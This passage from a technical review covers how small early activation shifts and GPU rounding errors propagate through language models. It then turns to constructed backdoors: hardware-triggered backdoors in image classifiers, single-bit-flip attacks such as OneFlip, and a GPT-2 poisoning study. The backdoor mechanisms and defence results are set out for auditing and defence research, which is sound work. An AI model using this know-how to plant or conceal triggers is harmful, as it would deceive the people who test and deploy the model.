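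They then held either the attention outputs or the feed-forward outputs constant while the activation moved from A to B. Fixing the attention outputs made little difference, but fixing the feed-forward outputs removed the flat stretches entirely. A version of the model without layer normalisation produced almost the same curves as the original. This suggests that in GPT-2 Large the feed-forward layers produce the flat stretches and that layer normalisation is not essential to them.

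A boundary of this kind is much larger in scale than a single unit's threshold. Janiak and colleagues typically found one jump in the output between two unrelated prompts, even though hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B alone switched sign along the way. Most individual switches therefore have little visible effect. The output changes sharply only where the combined response of many units is steep.

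### Restored to normal, but not always to the same answer

A shift might disappear before it reaches the output if later layers pull altered activations back towards ordinary ones. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) examined this in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They rotated an activation in steps through a full circle, keeping its length fixed, and measured how quickly the output of the following layers changed at each angle. Natural activations lay in basins where the output changed slowly. When the rotation was along a random direction, the output changed fastest at about 90 degrees on either side of the natural activation.

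A shift in a random direction would have to be very large to get that far. In thousands of dimensions, a random shift is almost at right angles to the activation, so even a shift as long as the activation turns the activation by only about 45 degrees.

Two natural activations usually had a barrier between them, a stretch where the output changed quickly. Artificial activations with similar statistics mostly had no barrier between them and shared a basin. When they entered the network, the artificial activations became shorter at many layers, while natural activations grew moderately. After more layers, the artificial activations' growth approached the natural rate, which Finlayson and colleagues interpret as a gradual return to the part of activation space that ordinary text occupies.

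Ordinary activations occupy many basins, so a model can return to ordinary activations without returning to its original answer. Finlayson and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B Instruct the harmless question "Why is the sky blue?" and moved the activation at only the first token of the reply in a direction associated with refusals. The model refused to answer. The activations at later tokens also tended to lie in the refusal basin, although the researchers had not altered them.

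Their language experiment gives better evidence that the basins play a part in the change. They added a vector to activations from English text to make Llama 3.1 8B predict a Chinese character next. One method used the same strength for every token, tuned beforehand for the best results. The other chose a strength for each token that placed its activation at the bottom of the neighbouring basin. On text from a different source than the tuning text, the share of non-Chinese predictions was 8.2 per cent with the fixed strength and 6.6 per cent with the per-token strength. The improvement is modest, but it fits the theory's prediction that a push can miss a basin by being too weak or too strong.

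### Why some directions leave a flat region sooner

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, studied how the effect of a shift in the early layers depends on its direction. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-9B and repeated the central test in five other models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. At layer 2 they rotated the last token's activation towards a chosen direction, without changing its length, and measured the effect at the second-to-last layer.

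Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested some directions that represented concepts and others that were random. They found the gender direction, for example, by averaging the difference between activations for pairs of sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". Turning activations by a small angle had little effect with either kind of direction, but concept directions generally had more effect than random ones at the same angle. The effect on next-token probabilities differed by a factor of up to about 70 between the most and least responsive directions.

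They also compared pure concept directions with mixtures of two. Let s₁ and s₂ be the sizes of turn that push the effect past a set threshold along each direction alone, and let x₁ and x₂ be the parts of a mixed turn that lie along the two directions. The mixed turn reaches the threshold when

(x₁/s₁)^p + (x₂/s₂)^p = 1.

If p = 2, the model's response depends only on the overall size of the turn, after adjusting for each direction's sensitivity. If p is larger, a mixture must go further than a pure direction to have the same effect. The average p was 2.42 for concept directions and 2.03 for random ones. At p = 2.42, an equal mixture must go about 6 per cent further, so concept directions differ measurably but only slightly from random ones. Differences in sensitivity between single directions are much larger.

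Theories of how networks store many concepts in few dimensions predict this pattern, because a network with overlapping concepts has to suppress the resulting interference without suppressing the concepts themselves. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim caution that the flat regions may instead come from some other kind of learned robustness. In either case, an auditor cannot reliably use the effect of random noise at layer 2 to predict the effect of a shift in a chosen direction.

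Janiak and colleagues found no clear stable regions in the Gemma models they tried, while Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that Gemma-2-9B resisted small changes to its activations. The two groups used different shifts and measures, and perhaps different generations of the model, so the lack of clear stable regions may not extend to the whole Gemma family.

### Very small shifts and proportional responses

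Jaca and colleagues added much smaller random shifts, with lengths of 0.00025 to 0.0005, to the embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) of a 28-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters. Shifts this small are barely distinguishable from rounding error in the model's arithmetic. They grew rapidly over the first few layers, stayed about the same size through the middle of the network and shrank in the last layers. A second model, with 3.8 billion parameters, behaved similarly.

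In the middle layers, the size of the response was nearly proportional to the size of the initial shift. The exponent was 0.993 ± 0.007, where 1 would mean exact proportionality, so doubling the initial shift multiplies the response by 1.99. The straight-line estimate behind the flip condition therefore works well for random shifts of this size, at least up to the middle layers.

A shift can grow in the first layers without every unit amplifying it. Jaca and colleagues found that the feed-forward units there shrink a random shift on average. But the residual stream keeps the original shift and adds each unit's response to it, as in random residual networks, so even weak responses can enlarge the shift over several layers. Attention units and most later feed-forward units amplify the shift more strongly, while normalisation limits its growth.

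Luick (2024), in *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs*, measured how a change to one token spreads to others. Luick shortened one token's vector by a chosen percentage at the network's input and recorded the changes at every later position. In Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-2-XL, the size of these changes was proportional to the reduction for reductions below about 10 per cent.

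Shortening a vector does not change its direction, and the first normalisation removes the change in length. But the first attention unit adds its output to the shortened vector, so the sum points in a slightly different direction. After the first layer of Gemma-2-2B, the response was almost at right angles to the stream, meaning that it mostly changed the stream's direction rather than its length.

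The input was a sequence of 64 random tokens followed by an exact copy. Luick found a response at the altered token and a strong one 63 positions later, just before the same token appears in the copy, where a model that has recognised the repetition predicts it. The effect of an early shift is therefore uneven across the text, and an auditor who checks only the altered position could miss where it matters. The pattern may differ in ordinary prose, since all the sequences consisted of random tokens.

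In Gemma-2-2B this remote response grew gradually, with noticeable increases from attention in layers 6 and 22, then rose steeply in the last two layers, mostly because of feed-forward units. Jaca and colleagues found that the shift instead contracted at the end of their model. They followed the altered state itself through the network, while Luick measured the response at a different token, so the late contraction may not apply to every route by which a shift reaches the output.

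### How proportional responses fit with sudden jumps

The table sets out the conditions under which each kind of result appeared.

| Models | Early shift | Size | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo and Qwen2, 0.5 to 7 billion parameters | Towards another prompt's activation | Up to the full difference between prompts | Distance in the final vector, relative to the full swap | Flat, then a jump, then flat |
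| Gemma-2-9B and five others | Towards concept or random directions | Turns of increasing angle | Distance at the second-to-last layer | Resistant to small turns, with large differences between directions |
| A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model | Random | Length of 0.00025 to 0.0005 | Distance in the middle layers | Proportional |
| Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, GPT-2-XL | Shortening of one token's vector | Below about 10 per cent | Average distance at each later position | Proportional |

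Size accounts for much of the apparent conflict. Almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch, including the flat part of an S-shaped one. Take an invented example in which the output moves from 0 to 1 according to

1 / (1 + e^(−12(α − 0.5))).

The first fifth of the path from α = 0 to α = 1 produces about 2 per cent of the total change, and the middle fifth about 54 per cent. The start looks flat on a graph because its slope is about 0.03, compared with 3 in the middle. Yet the response almost exactly doubles when α rises from 0.001 to 0.002. An exponent near 1 shows that the response is proportional, but not how large the gain is or what happens further along the path.

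The effect of a shift also depends on its direction. A random shift may never approach a boundary that a shift towards another prompt's activation would cross halfway there. Experiments with random noise can therefore confirm that the effect grows in proportion to the shift over a wide range of sizes, without showing any sign of the jump. Luick's shifts had a fixed direction, set by each token's own vector, and were not aimed at another activation either.

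Averaging can also hide jumps. Luick averaged over many positions and 32 sequences. If one response in a hundred jumps at any given strength, the average still rises smoothly. Janiak and colleagues first plotted individual pairs, where a jump is easy to see. The experiments also used different models, but this is probably a smaller factor, since Luick found proportional responses in one Llama model and Janiak and colleagues report seeing flat regions in other Llama models.

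Even a strictly proportional response can produce a sudden change of answer, because the model must choose a single token. Jaca and colleagues generated text from the original and altered runs, always picking the token with the highest logit. In about 90 per cent of pairs, the two texts were identical at first, and the distance between their hidden activations sometimes shrank. Then one token differed, and because it became part of the input for everything that followed, the texts quickly diverged.

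A long text involves many token choices, and a slight shift can change the output if just one of them has a small enough logit margin. This doesn't require a boundary in activation space. The outputs then separate mainly because of the first different token, so the behaviour, which Jaca and colleagues call chaotic, differs from the layer-by-layer growth in chaotic random networks.

The effect also depends on whether later tokens can still attend to the altered ones. When Jaca and colleagues restricted attention to a window of recent tokens, windows of intermediate length often prevented any divergence. The first generated tokens were the same, and by the time they filled the window, it no longer included the altered prompt. With a long window, the prompt stayed in the window and the texts eventually diverged.

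### Which early shifts disappear and which cross a boundary

A small shift in a random direction is the most likely to disappear. It becomes a smaller share of the residual stream as the stream grows, the feed-forward layers respond weakly to it, and what remains is unlikely to align with the direction that separates the top two logits. Shifts in directions that the next layer cancels should also fade quickly, whatever their size. Neither kind of shift is likely to change a decision that has a wide margin.

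A shift is much more likely to cross a boundary if it points towards another state that the model uses. Steering tests by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest how large such a shift must be. They gave Gemma-2-9B the opening "The other day I met someone who". Turning the activation 30 degrees towards poverty at layer 2 led to a continuation about a person too poor to buy food, and turning it 20 degrees towards the feminine led to one about a woman with earrings. These turns shift the activation by about half and a third of its length, respectively, which is large compared with Jaca's random shifts.

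Several small shifts can have the same effect as one large one. Researchers who induce refusals usually add a weak vector at every token position, while Finlayson and colleagues induced a refusal with a stronger change at a single position. An early-layer bias repeated across a prompt may therefore change the output even when the shift at each token looks harmless. Shifts along the common component of the stream are another exception, because they move the thresholds of many units together.

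A slight shift can also change the output if it starts close to a boundary. The interpolation experiments started from ordinary activations, which mostly lay well inside a stable region, and none of them tested a model with a planted trigger. Training a backdoor can change the later layers as well as the early shift, so it could place a boundary just beyond the ordinary activations. A small step in the right direction would then cross the boundary, but random noise would almost never reveal it.

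## Rounding errors: a natural test of early amplification

When the same language model processes the same prompt on two different GPUs, its activations usually differ slightly because of rounding. These differences are among the smallest possible early biases, and nobody chose their direction, so they show how much a network amplifies an untargeted shift.

These differences between two set-ups normally recur when the input is repeated, because a program running on a given GPU, with matrices of a given shape, adds the same numbers in the same order. But rounding happens in every layer, so a changed answer is not by itself evidence of early amplification.

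### Why the same model gives different numbers

A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after every addition, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in BF16, a 16-bit format that many language models use. The next number BF16 can represent after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half of that gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If 0.0016 is added to 1.0 first, the result rounds back to 1.0, and so does the result of then adding 0.0027. In the more precise 32-bit format, FP32, both orders give the same result for these numbers, but some other sums still depend on the order.

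Each number that a matrix multiplication produces is a sum of hundreds or thousands of products, and a GPU splits the sum into pieces that it adds in parallel. The software chooses how to split the sum according to the GPU model and the shape of the matrices (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*). The GPU's specialised multiplication circuits also round in undocumented ways that differ between hardware generations. Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, give the example of adding up the squares of 10,000 entries, each equal to 0.01. The exact answer is 1, but an Nvidia A100 GPU returns 0.99999994, and its successor, the H100, returns 0.99999905.

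The shape of the matrices also depends on the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together, so a model's rounding can change because other people are using it at the same time.

Much of the error arises when GPU routines store their results. Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026) found in *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* that most routines already add in FP32 but lose precision when they save their results in 16 bits. To check this, they ran a model entirely in FP32 and cut off digits only where one routine passes its result to the next. The more digits they kept, the fewer answers changed.

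The size of the error depends mainly on the number format. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran prompts alone and then in a batch of 32, and measured how much the logit margin moved. It moved eight times as much in BF16 as in FP16. Both are 16-bit formats, but FP16 keeps three more binary digits of each number, which makes its rounding errors eight times smaller (2³ = 8). Batch size, position in the text, activation length and several measures of the model's uncertainty each changed the typical size of the movement by less than 30 per cent.

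The differences can also disappear by coincidence. In one test, batching changed the margin at about 55 per cent of steps for sequences of 256 tokens and at none for sequences of 512. An auditor who checks a model's reproducibility at only one length could therefore be misled.

### The avalanche in the first layers

In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to such tiny differences by adding shifts of many sizes to the vectors that enter the first layer. They ran two open language models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, mostly in FP32, and recorded the final vector before the unembedding matrix. They describe an "avalanche effect" in the early layers, where a tiny shift either grows rapidly or vanishes completely.

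The outcome depends on the size of the shift, and they distinguish three regimes. In the constant regime, the shift is so small that rounding removes it and the final vector stays the same to the last bit. In Llama-3.1-8B, this typically happened to shifts shorter than about 10⁻¹⁰. Shifts just above that size fall in the chaotic regime, where rounding errors dominate the response. Much larger shifts, such as 0.1, fall in the signal-dominated regime, where the network responds to the shift itself and amplifies some directions far more than others.

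In the chaotic regime, the direction of the original shift hardly matters. Shifts of length 10⁻¹⁰ all grew in much the same way, whether they were in directions that the network should amplify strongly, directions that should have almost no effect, or a random direction. This is probably because a shift has an effect only if it changes the last digit of at least one stored number. The resulting difference is one rounding step in size, whatever the length of the original shift, and the rounding determines its direction.

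The plateaus in the constant regime are about 10⁻¹⁰ wide and exist because computers store numbers with limited precision. They are different from the stable regions of trained transformers, which cover a sizeable part of the distance between two prompts.

Islam and colleagues then increased the shift in very small steps and divided each change in the final vector by the size of the step. The table gives the results for 100 prompts per dataset on Llama and ten on GPT-OSS. TruthfulQA contains general-knowledge questions and AdvBench contains harmful requests.

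| Model and dataset | Median rate of change | Mean rate of change | Largest drift of the final vector | Mean logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 0 | 8.8 million | 0.015 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench | 0 | 3.8 million | 0.0001 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, TruthfulQA | 0 | 0.26 million | 0.0003 | 0.98 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, AdvBench | 0 | 0.68 million | 0.0003 | 0.62 |

The median is zero because most steps changed nothing. The mean is enormous because a few steps caused a jump, and even a small jump divided by a tiny step gives a large number. For example, a jump of 0.0001 over a step of 10⁻¹⁰ is a rate of one million.

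These rates therefore say little about how strongly the network amplifies a real signal. Wong, Sun and Sinha (2026), in *Induced Numerical Instability*, separate errors that come from limited precision from sensitivity that is part of the trained function and that no extra precision can remove. If the function's output changes by at most L times the change in its input x, and ε is the relative rounding error of the number format, they show that rounding the input and the output changes the result by at most about

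Lε|x| + ε|f(x)|.

The first term is the error from rounding the input, after the network has amplified it, and the second is the error from rounding the output. A real network also rounds at every step in between.

Islam and colleagues estimated L directly for the prompt "The capital of France is". They calculated that the network should amplify the most sensitive direction by a factor of 615, but a single measurement with a tiny shift gave more than 900. When they added random noise and averaged over 100 runs, most of the rounding error cancelled out and the estimate settled near 600. A true gain of about 600 is large, but it is thousands of times smaller than the means in the table.

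It is also enough to explain the smaller drifts. For an input vector of length 1 in FP32, where ε is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, the first term of the bound is roughly 0.00004, and the smallest drift in the table is less than three times that.

Drifts of this size are very unlikely to flip a decision with an ordinary margin, and the margins in these runs barely moved. For a drift of 0.0001 to flip a decision with a margin of 0.62, the readout direction would need a length of about 6,000, even if the drift pointed exactly the right way.

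Islam and colleagues had to construct a near tie to observe flips. They started from the same prompt about France, which normally has a clear leading token, and altered its input vectors until the top two logits were almost equal. They then applied a grid of small shifts around that point, spaced 10⁻¹⁰ apart, and recorded the winning token at each grid point. The winning token differed between about 16 per cent of neighbouring pairs, and the grid broke up into roughly 800 separate regions. A straight boundary across a grid of that size would separate at most about half a per cent of neighbouring pairs. The result was similar when one of the grid's two axes was a direction that the network should barely amplify.

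### How often a real decision is close enough to flip

Near ties also occur naturally. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared 32,640 next-token predictions by Qwen2.5-0.5B in FP16, running the sequences one at a time and in batches of 32. The top token changed in 62 cases. All 62 had a logit margin below 0.05, although only 4.3 per cent of the predictions had margins that small. Fewer than one in twenty of these small-margin predictions flipped, because the rounding difference must also favour the second-ranked token and exceed the margin.

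Cooper and colleagues measured margins over 2.6 million generated tokens from three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The median margin was between 4 and 19, but about 1 per cent of positions had a margin below 0.1, and roughly one in 10,000 had a margin below 0.001. In this range the share of positions with a margin below x is close to ρx, where ρ is between 0.06 and 0.17, depending on the model.

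This rule makes it possible to predict flips. In BF16, moving a model to a different type of GPU typically changed the margin by about 0.063. About half of these changes reduce the margin rather than increase it. With ρ = 0.1, the chance of a flip at any one token is then about

½ × 0.1 × 0.063 ≈ 0.003.

The chance of at least one flip is about 47 per cent over 200 tokens and 96 per cent over 1,000. Cooper and colleagues made the same calculation with the full range of measured changes, and typically predicted about 1.5 times the measured share of differing outputs. That is fairly accurate for a calculation that uses only the margins and the size of the rounding differences, not where in the network the differences began.

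By the same rule, ten times more precision reduces flips only tenfold, and flips remain possible at any precision short of exact agreement. Zhu and colleagues instead describe a threshold, with harmless errors below it and far more changed answers above it. But their results for Qwen3-14B look more gradual. Reducing the typical error in the final vector about 30-fold made changed answers about nine times rarer, and a 300-fold reduction made them about 115 times rarer. A distribution of margins that extends down to zero would produce this gradual decline.

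Rounding also creates some of the ties. Between 16 and 32, BF16 can represent only multiples of 0.125, so two slightly different logits in that range may end up equal. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared a small model's output in BF16 and FP16 on 100 mathematical word problems. The outputs diverged on 59 of them, and in 30 of those the top two logits were exactly tied at the first token that differed.

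### How one changed token alters the rest of the text

As long as both runs choose the same tokens, rounding differences have little opportunity to build up from one token to the next. Each chosen token enters the first layer as exactly the same vector in both runs, so any difference in the logits is lost. Some differences survive in the stored activations of earlier tokens, which affect later computations through attention.

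After the first flip, the runs diverge because they receive different tokens as input, as in the paired texts that Jaca and colleagues generated. The vectors of two tokens differ by far more than any rounding error.

Yuan and colleagues give an example of such a flip. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In another, "have" was ahead, with 46.65 per cent to 46.64 per cent for "know". The logit margins are about 0.125 and 0.0002.

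Yuan and colleagues ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, always choosing the top token. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning, more than 90 per cent of answers to one set of mathematics problems differed between configurations in BF16, compared with 2.2 per cent in FP32. On a harder competition test with only 30 problems, where one changed answer moves the score by more than 3 points, its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. The length of an individual answer had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens.

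The two models without long reasoning varied much less, by about 120 to 210 tokens on the same test. A longer text has more places where a flip can occur and more text after the flip that can change.

Outputs with different text can still lead to the same conclusion. Du and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-3B in BF16 and FP16 and had it write short programs. Only 26 per cent of the outputs matched token for token, but 98 per cent of the programs gave the same result when tested. But on mathematical word problems, 19 per cent of the model's answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. Almost as many changed in one direction as in the other, so overall accuracy moved by just one point.

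Zhu and colleagues compared models' final answers to 4,500 medical, legal and financial problems with those from an FP32 reference run. When the models ran in BF16, 8 to 17 per cent of the answers differed, depending on the model. When they ran in FP32 on other hardware, about 0.01 per cent differed.

Whether a difference grows also depends on how the output returns to the model. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, studied a loop in which the model's next input is the average of all the token vectors, weighted by their probabilities, rather than a single chosen token. Depending on the settings, the loop either settles into a repeating pattern or behaves chaotically. Even in FP64, which is more precise than FP32, changing only the batch layout altered the text of 173 of 192 chaotic loops in the smallest model, but only 7 of 192 repeating ones. Chaotic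 loops enlarge small differences and repeating loops shrink them, so growth in this system does not require a sudden switch between tokens. Ordinary text generation differs because it selects one token at a time and its context keeps growing.

### Hardware differences as a backdoor trigger

Möller and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit these rounding differences. They altered image classifiers so that one chosen image received different labels on different GPUs. The hardware activates the backdoor, not a trigger in the image. A company might test such a model on one type of GPU, find nothing wrong, and deploy it on another type where it misclassifies the image.

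The attack changes the model until the chosen image lies almost exactly on the boundary between two classes, then makes further small changes so that rounding differences push the image to opposite sides on the two devices. Möller and colleagues tested three common image classifiers on five Nvidia GPU set-ups. In FP32, success rates were mostly above 94 per cent, and the altered models typically kept 99.8 per cent of their original performance. The attack failed for one classifier on one pair of set-ups, where the results were identical to the last bit.

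For the vision transformer, an image classifier, moving the boundary was enough in 56 per cent of cases for ordinary rounding differences between the GPUs to flip the label. With both steps, success rose to 96 per cent. The attack works in FP32, even though natural flips are rare at that precision, because the attacker can make the margin as small as necessary. But the success rate fell as the number of chosen images rose, and the attack became ineffective beyond about four.

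Möller and colleagues used a form of activation patching to find where the decisive differences arose. They ran the image through the first layers on one GPU, copied the activation to another GPU and ran the remaining layers there. Moving the switching point one layer at a time shows how much each layer contributes to the change of label.

In the vision transformer, the dominant layer was the first, which converts image patches into vectors and produced the largest rounding differences. In the other two classifiers, ResNet and EfficientNet, no single layer was decisive. The gap between the two logits rose and fell from layer to layer like a random walk and occasionally crossed zero.

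Even in the vision transformer, the attack did not depend on rounding differences in the first layer. Some pairs of GPUs gave identical results for this layer, yet the attack succeeded just as often. Möller and colleagues also repeated the attack while changing only the first layer's parameters, and the success rate stayed at 95 per cent. The changed parameters could move the image close to the boundary, and rounding in later layers could then determine the label. The tampered layer may therefore not be the layer where the two runs first diverge.

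They also tested four defences. The figures in the table are the shares of working backdoors that survived.

| Defence | Backdoors that still worked |
|---|---|
| Small random changes to the input | Most, up to about 1,000 rounding steps, then a rapid decline |
| A different batch size | Anywhere from almost all to almost none, depending on the model and hardware |
| Running the FP32 model partly in 16-bit formats | About 25 per cent (vision transformer), 20 per cent (EfficientNet) and 10 per cent (ResNet) |
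| One step of training on clean images | 6.0 per cent (vision transformer), 0.3 per cent (ResNet) and 0 per cent (EfficientNet) |

A single training step on 256 ordinary images removed most of the backdoors, and after three steps fewer than 1 per cent remained in any of the classifiers. This is probably because even one small training step moves the decision boundary much further than a rounding difference moves the image. The result should not reassure an auditor about other kinds of backdoor, such as those made by changing stored weights, because their triggers can shift the logits by a wide margin and do not need to rely on a near tie.

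### Early origin or small margin

If early amplification decided which answers change, rounding would change the activations more in runs that diverge. Du and colleagues checked this in TinyLlama, a 22-layer model with 1.1 billion parameters. They compared BF16 with FP16 at the first token that differed, and at a matched token in prompts where the outputs agreed. The average difference in the activations after the last layer was 1.02 for the prompts that diverged and 1.14 for those that agreed. The average logit margin was 0.039 for the prompts that diverged and about 150 times larger, 5.7, for those that agreed.

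Some of that gap is inevitable, because a small rounding difference can only flip a token with a small margin. The similar activation differences are more informative, because they mean that errors had accumulated through the layers just as much in the prompts where no token flipped.

Du and colleagues estimate that about 98 per cent of the disturbance to the logits arises in the final multiplication by the unembedding matrix, after all the layers. This probably overstates that step's role. Recomputing it in FP32 at the few positions with very small margins raised the share of identical outputs from 41 to 63 per cent, but doing all the arithmetic in FP32 raised it to 88 per cent, so rounding in the layers must matter too. That rounding became dominant when they ran eight or more requests together or used 8-bit numbers throughout the network, and recomputing the last step then helped little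 or not at all.

Zhu and colleagues traced the error in the final vector back to the layers where it arose. The total error grew exponentially with depth, but the first layers contributed a small share, even though their errors had the most layers in which to grow. Leaving these layers at lower precision while correcting the others raised the rate of changed answers by at most 0.23 percentage points. The early layers may contribute little because the residual stream's vectors are smaller in magnitude there, and rounding errors are proportional to the numbers being rounded.

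An early difference can still change a token on its own. Cooper and colleagues fixed the order of addition in all of a model's large matrix multiplications, which left the attention calculation as the main source of differences. In one run of Qwen3-4B, the first difference between GPUs appeared in the attention unit of the first layer and was about 6 × 10⁻⁸. It grew through the residual stream and changed one token out of 381,426. At that position, the top two tokens were exactly tied on one GPU and 0.0000038 apart on the other two.

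Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested the role of the margin more directly by training a small model to make its margins wider. The training did not reduce the largest rounding differences. On mathematical word problems, the number of flipped tokens fell by 35 per cent and the share of texts that diverged fell from 54 to 38 per cent, while accuracy dropped by 1 to 3 percentage points. The remaining flips had the same typical margin as before. The training therefore made near-ties rarer, but rounding could still flip the token where a near-tie remained.

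Rounding errors, then, changed tokens mainly because the margin was small. Early layers do amplify these errors, but they do so on almost every prompt, and the token seldom changes. This conclusion applies only to shifts that nobody designed to change the output.

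## Constructed backdoors: how few parameters are enough

Since 2019, researchers who build backdoors into image classifiers have reduced the number of stored bits they must change from dozens to one. Whether this is strong evidence that deep networks amplify tiny changes depends on which layer holds the changed weight, since a change in the last layer has no later layers to amplify it.

### From 84 bits to one

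In *TBT*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) changed 84 bits in 24 weights of ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million 8-bit weights, or 88 million bits. They also added a patch covering about a tenth of each test image. The network then assigned 92 per cent of the images to the class they had chosen. The images came from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

Clean accuracy fell from about 92 to 82 per cent, which the model's owner would probably notice. Changing 413 bits in 97 weights gave a clean accuracy of 89 per cent and a success rate of 93 per cent. The success rate also varied by target class, from 81 per cent for the hardest to 99 per cent for the easiest when Rakin and colleagues allowed 150 changed weights.

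ProFlip, published in 2021, flipped only 12 bits to backdoor a classifier of the same photographs, according to Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROBBIN*. Two methods from 2025 flip a single bit. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* introduces SOLEFLIP, which works on models with compressed, low-precision weights. Its average success rate was 98.9 per cent, with no average loss of clean accuracy. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, introduce OneFlip for models with 32-bit weights. On average, it succeeded on 99.6 per cent of triggered images and reduced clean accuracy by 0.06 percentage points.

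These counts are not strictly comparable. When Li and colleagues adapted TBT to 32-bit weights, it changed about 2,050 bits in ResNet-18 to reach 97 per cent. OneFlip also fits its trigger to the changed weight, so the trigger produces some of the effect that TBT got from changing more bits.

A count of changed parameters can also leave out preparation. In *One-bit Flip is All You Need* (2023), the attacker first tampers with training and releases a model that behaves normally. Flipping one bit, on average, then turns the model malicious. Li and colleagues point out that this attack makes the model misclassify only one chosen input. The attack resembles the hardware-triggered backdoors, whose builders also prepare the model for a particular image.

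### One neuron feeding one logit

OneFlip works because the effect of a weight depends on the activation it multiplies. In the last layer of a classifier, each logit is a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations. A neuron with activation a and weight w contributes w × a to the logit. If the weight changes by Δw, the logit changes by

Δw × a.

If the neuron's activation a is small on ordinary inputs, the weight change Δw has almost no effect on the logit. When a trigger makes the neuron activate strongly, the same Δw changes the logit substantially.

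Li and colleagues illustrate this with a weight that rises from 0.75 to 1.5 and an activation that the trigger raises from 0.1 to 10. The table combines those values with invented ones: the other neurons contribute 1 to the target class's logit and 8 to the leading class's logit, and this neuron's weight for the leading class is 0.5.

| Weight for target class | Activation | Target logit | Leading logit | Target minus leading |
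|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 1.075 | 8.05 | −6.975 |
| 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.15 | 8.05 | −6.9 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 8.5 | 13 | −4.5 |
| 1.5 | 10 | 16 | 13 | +3 |

The decision changes only in the last row. The new weight alone moves the gap by 0.075 and the trigger alone by about 2.5, but together they move it by almost 10. The extra 7.4 comes from the product of the two changes.

This design uses a large activation and only doubles the weight. Li and colleagues considered the opposite design, with a huge weight and a modest activation, but changing a single bit would typically make the weight so large that it ruined accuracy on clean inputs. In a test on ResNet-18, they set each last-layer weight in turn to values between 1 and 40. Many weights could be set as high as 30 with little harm to clean accuracy, but noticeably fewer could be set to 40.

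They also measured how often images landed in the target class with only the trigger, with only the changed bit, and with both.

| Images | Number of classes | Trigger alone | Changed bit alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 14.3% | 10.2% | 99.96% |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 4.6% | 3.3% | 99.35% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 1.4% | 1.3% | 99.93% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.65% | 0.11% | 99.33% |

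CIFAR-10's ten classes are equally common, so an accurate classifier assigns about 10 per cent of the images to each class anyway. The changed bit alone therefore had almost no effect.

### Which part of the network changes

TBT and OneFlip both change the final classification layer. Li and colleagues chose it because a single weight there has enough influence on the result. In the flip condition, u·Jd < −m, changing a last-layer weight alters the readout direction u but not J, the response of the earlier layers. Neither method is therefore evidence that later layers amplified a change made near the start. The counts for ProFlip (12 bits) and SOLEFLIP (one bit) don't show which layers were changed, so they don't settle whether such amplification occurred.

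The unmodified early layers still contribute by turning the trigger, a pattern of pixels, into a strong activation of one neuron. Trained classifiers respond strongly to some patterns even when their weights have not been altered. Li and colleagues built patterns meant to push any image into a chosen class without changing the model. These succeeded on 44 per cent of CIFAR-10 images and 56 per cent of ImageNet images.

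The trigger used by Roy and colleagues was stronger still. It covered about a tenth of the picture and, without any weight changes, sent 49 per cent of images to the target class in a 32-bit classifier and 62 per cent in an 8-bit version. Changing the weights raised these rates to 90 and 95 per cent, so more than half of the success came from the trigger alone. In OneFlip the trigger alone does little better than chance, so the changed weight makes a much larger difference. An attack success rate is hard to interpret without the rate for the same trigger on the unmodified model.

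The share of weights changed also depends on which weights are counted. OneFlip alters one of ResNet-18's 11 million weights, but only 512 of them feed directly into the target class's logit. The 24 weights that TBT alters are nearly 5 per cent of those 512.

The changed weight was one of many candidates. Flipping one bit could enlarge 789 of the 5,120 last-layer weights in the CIFAR-10 model in the required way, including at least 69 for each class. Not all of these would make a working backdoor, but an auditor still cannot watch only a few critical weights.

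### Early layers of a backdoored language model

*Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models* (Lamparth and Reuel, 2023) provides better evidence about early layers. Lamparth and Reuel did not try to keep the number of changes small. They fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on data in which 3 per cent of the examples were poisoned. Fine-tuning can change every weight, so they then looked for the parts of each model that the backdoor relied on.

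Their smallest models had three layers and 338,000 parameters. They trained these on strings of words in which positive words follow positive ones and negative words follow negative ones. The exception is a trigger word, itself positive, which switches the string to negative. They measured the backdoor by the share of negative words among the ten words with the highest logits after a positive word and the trigger.

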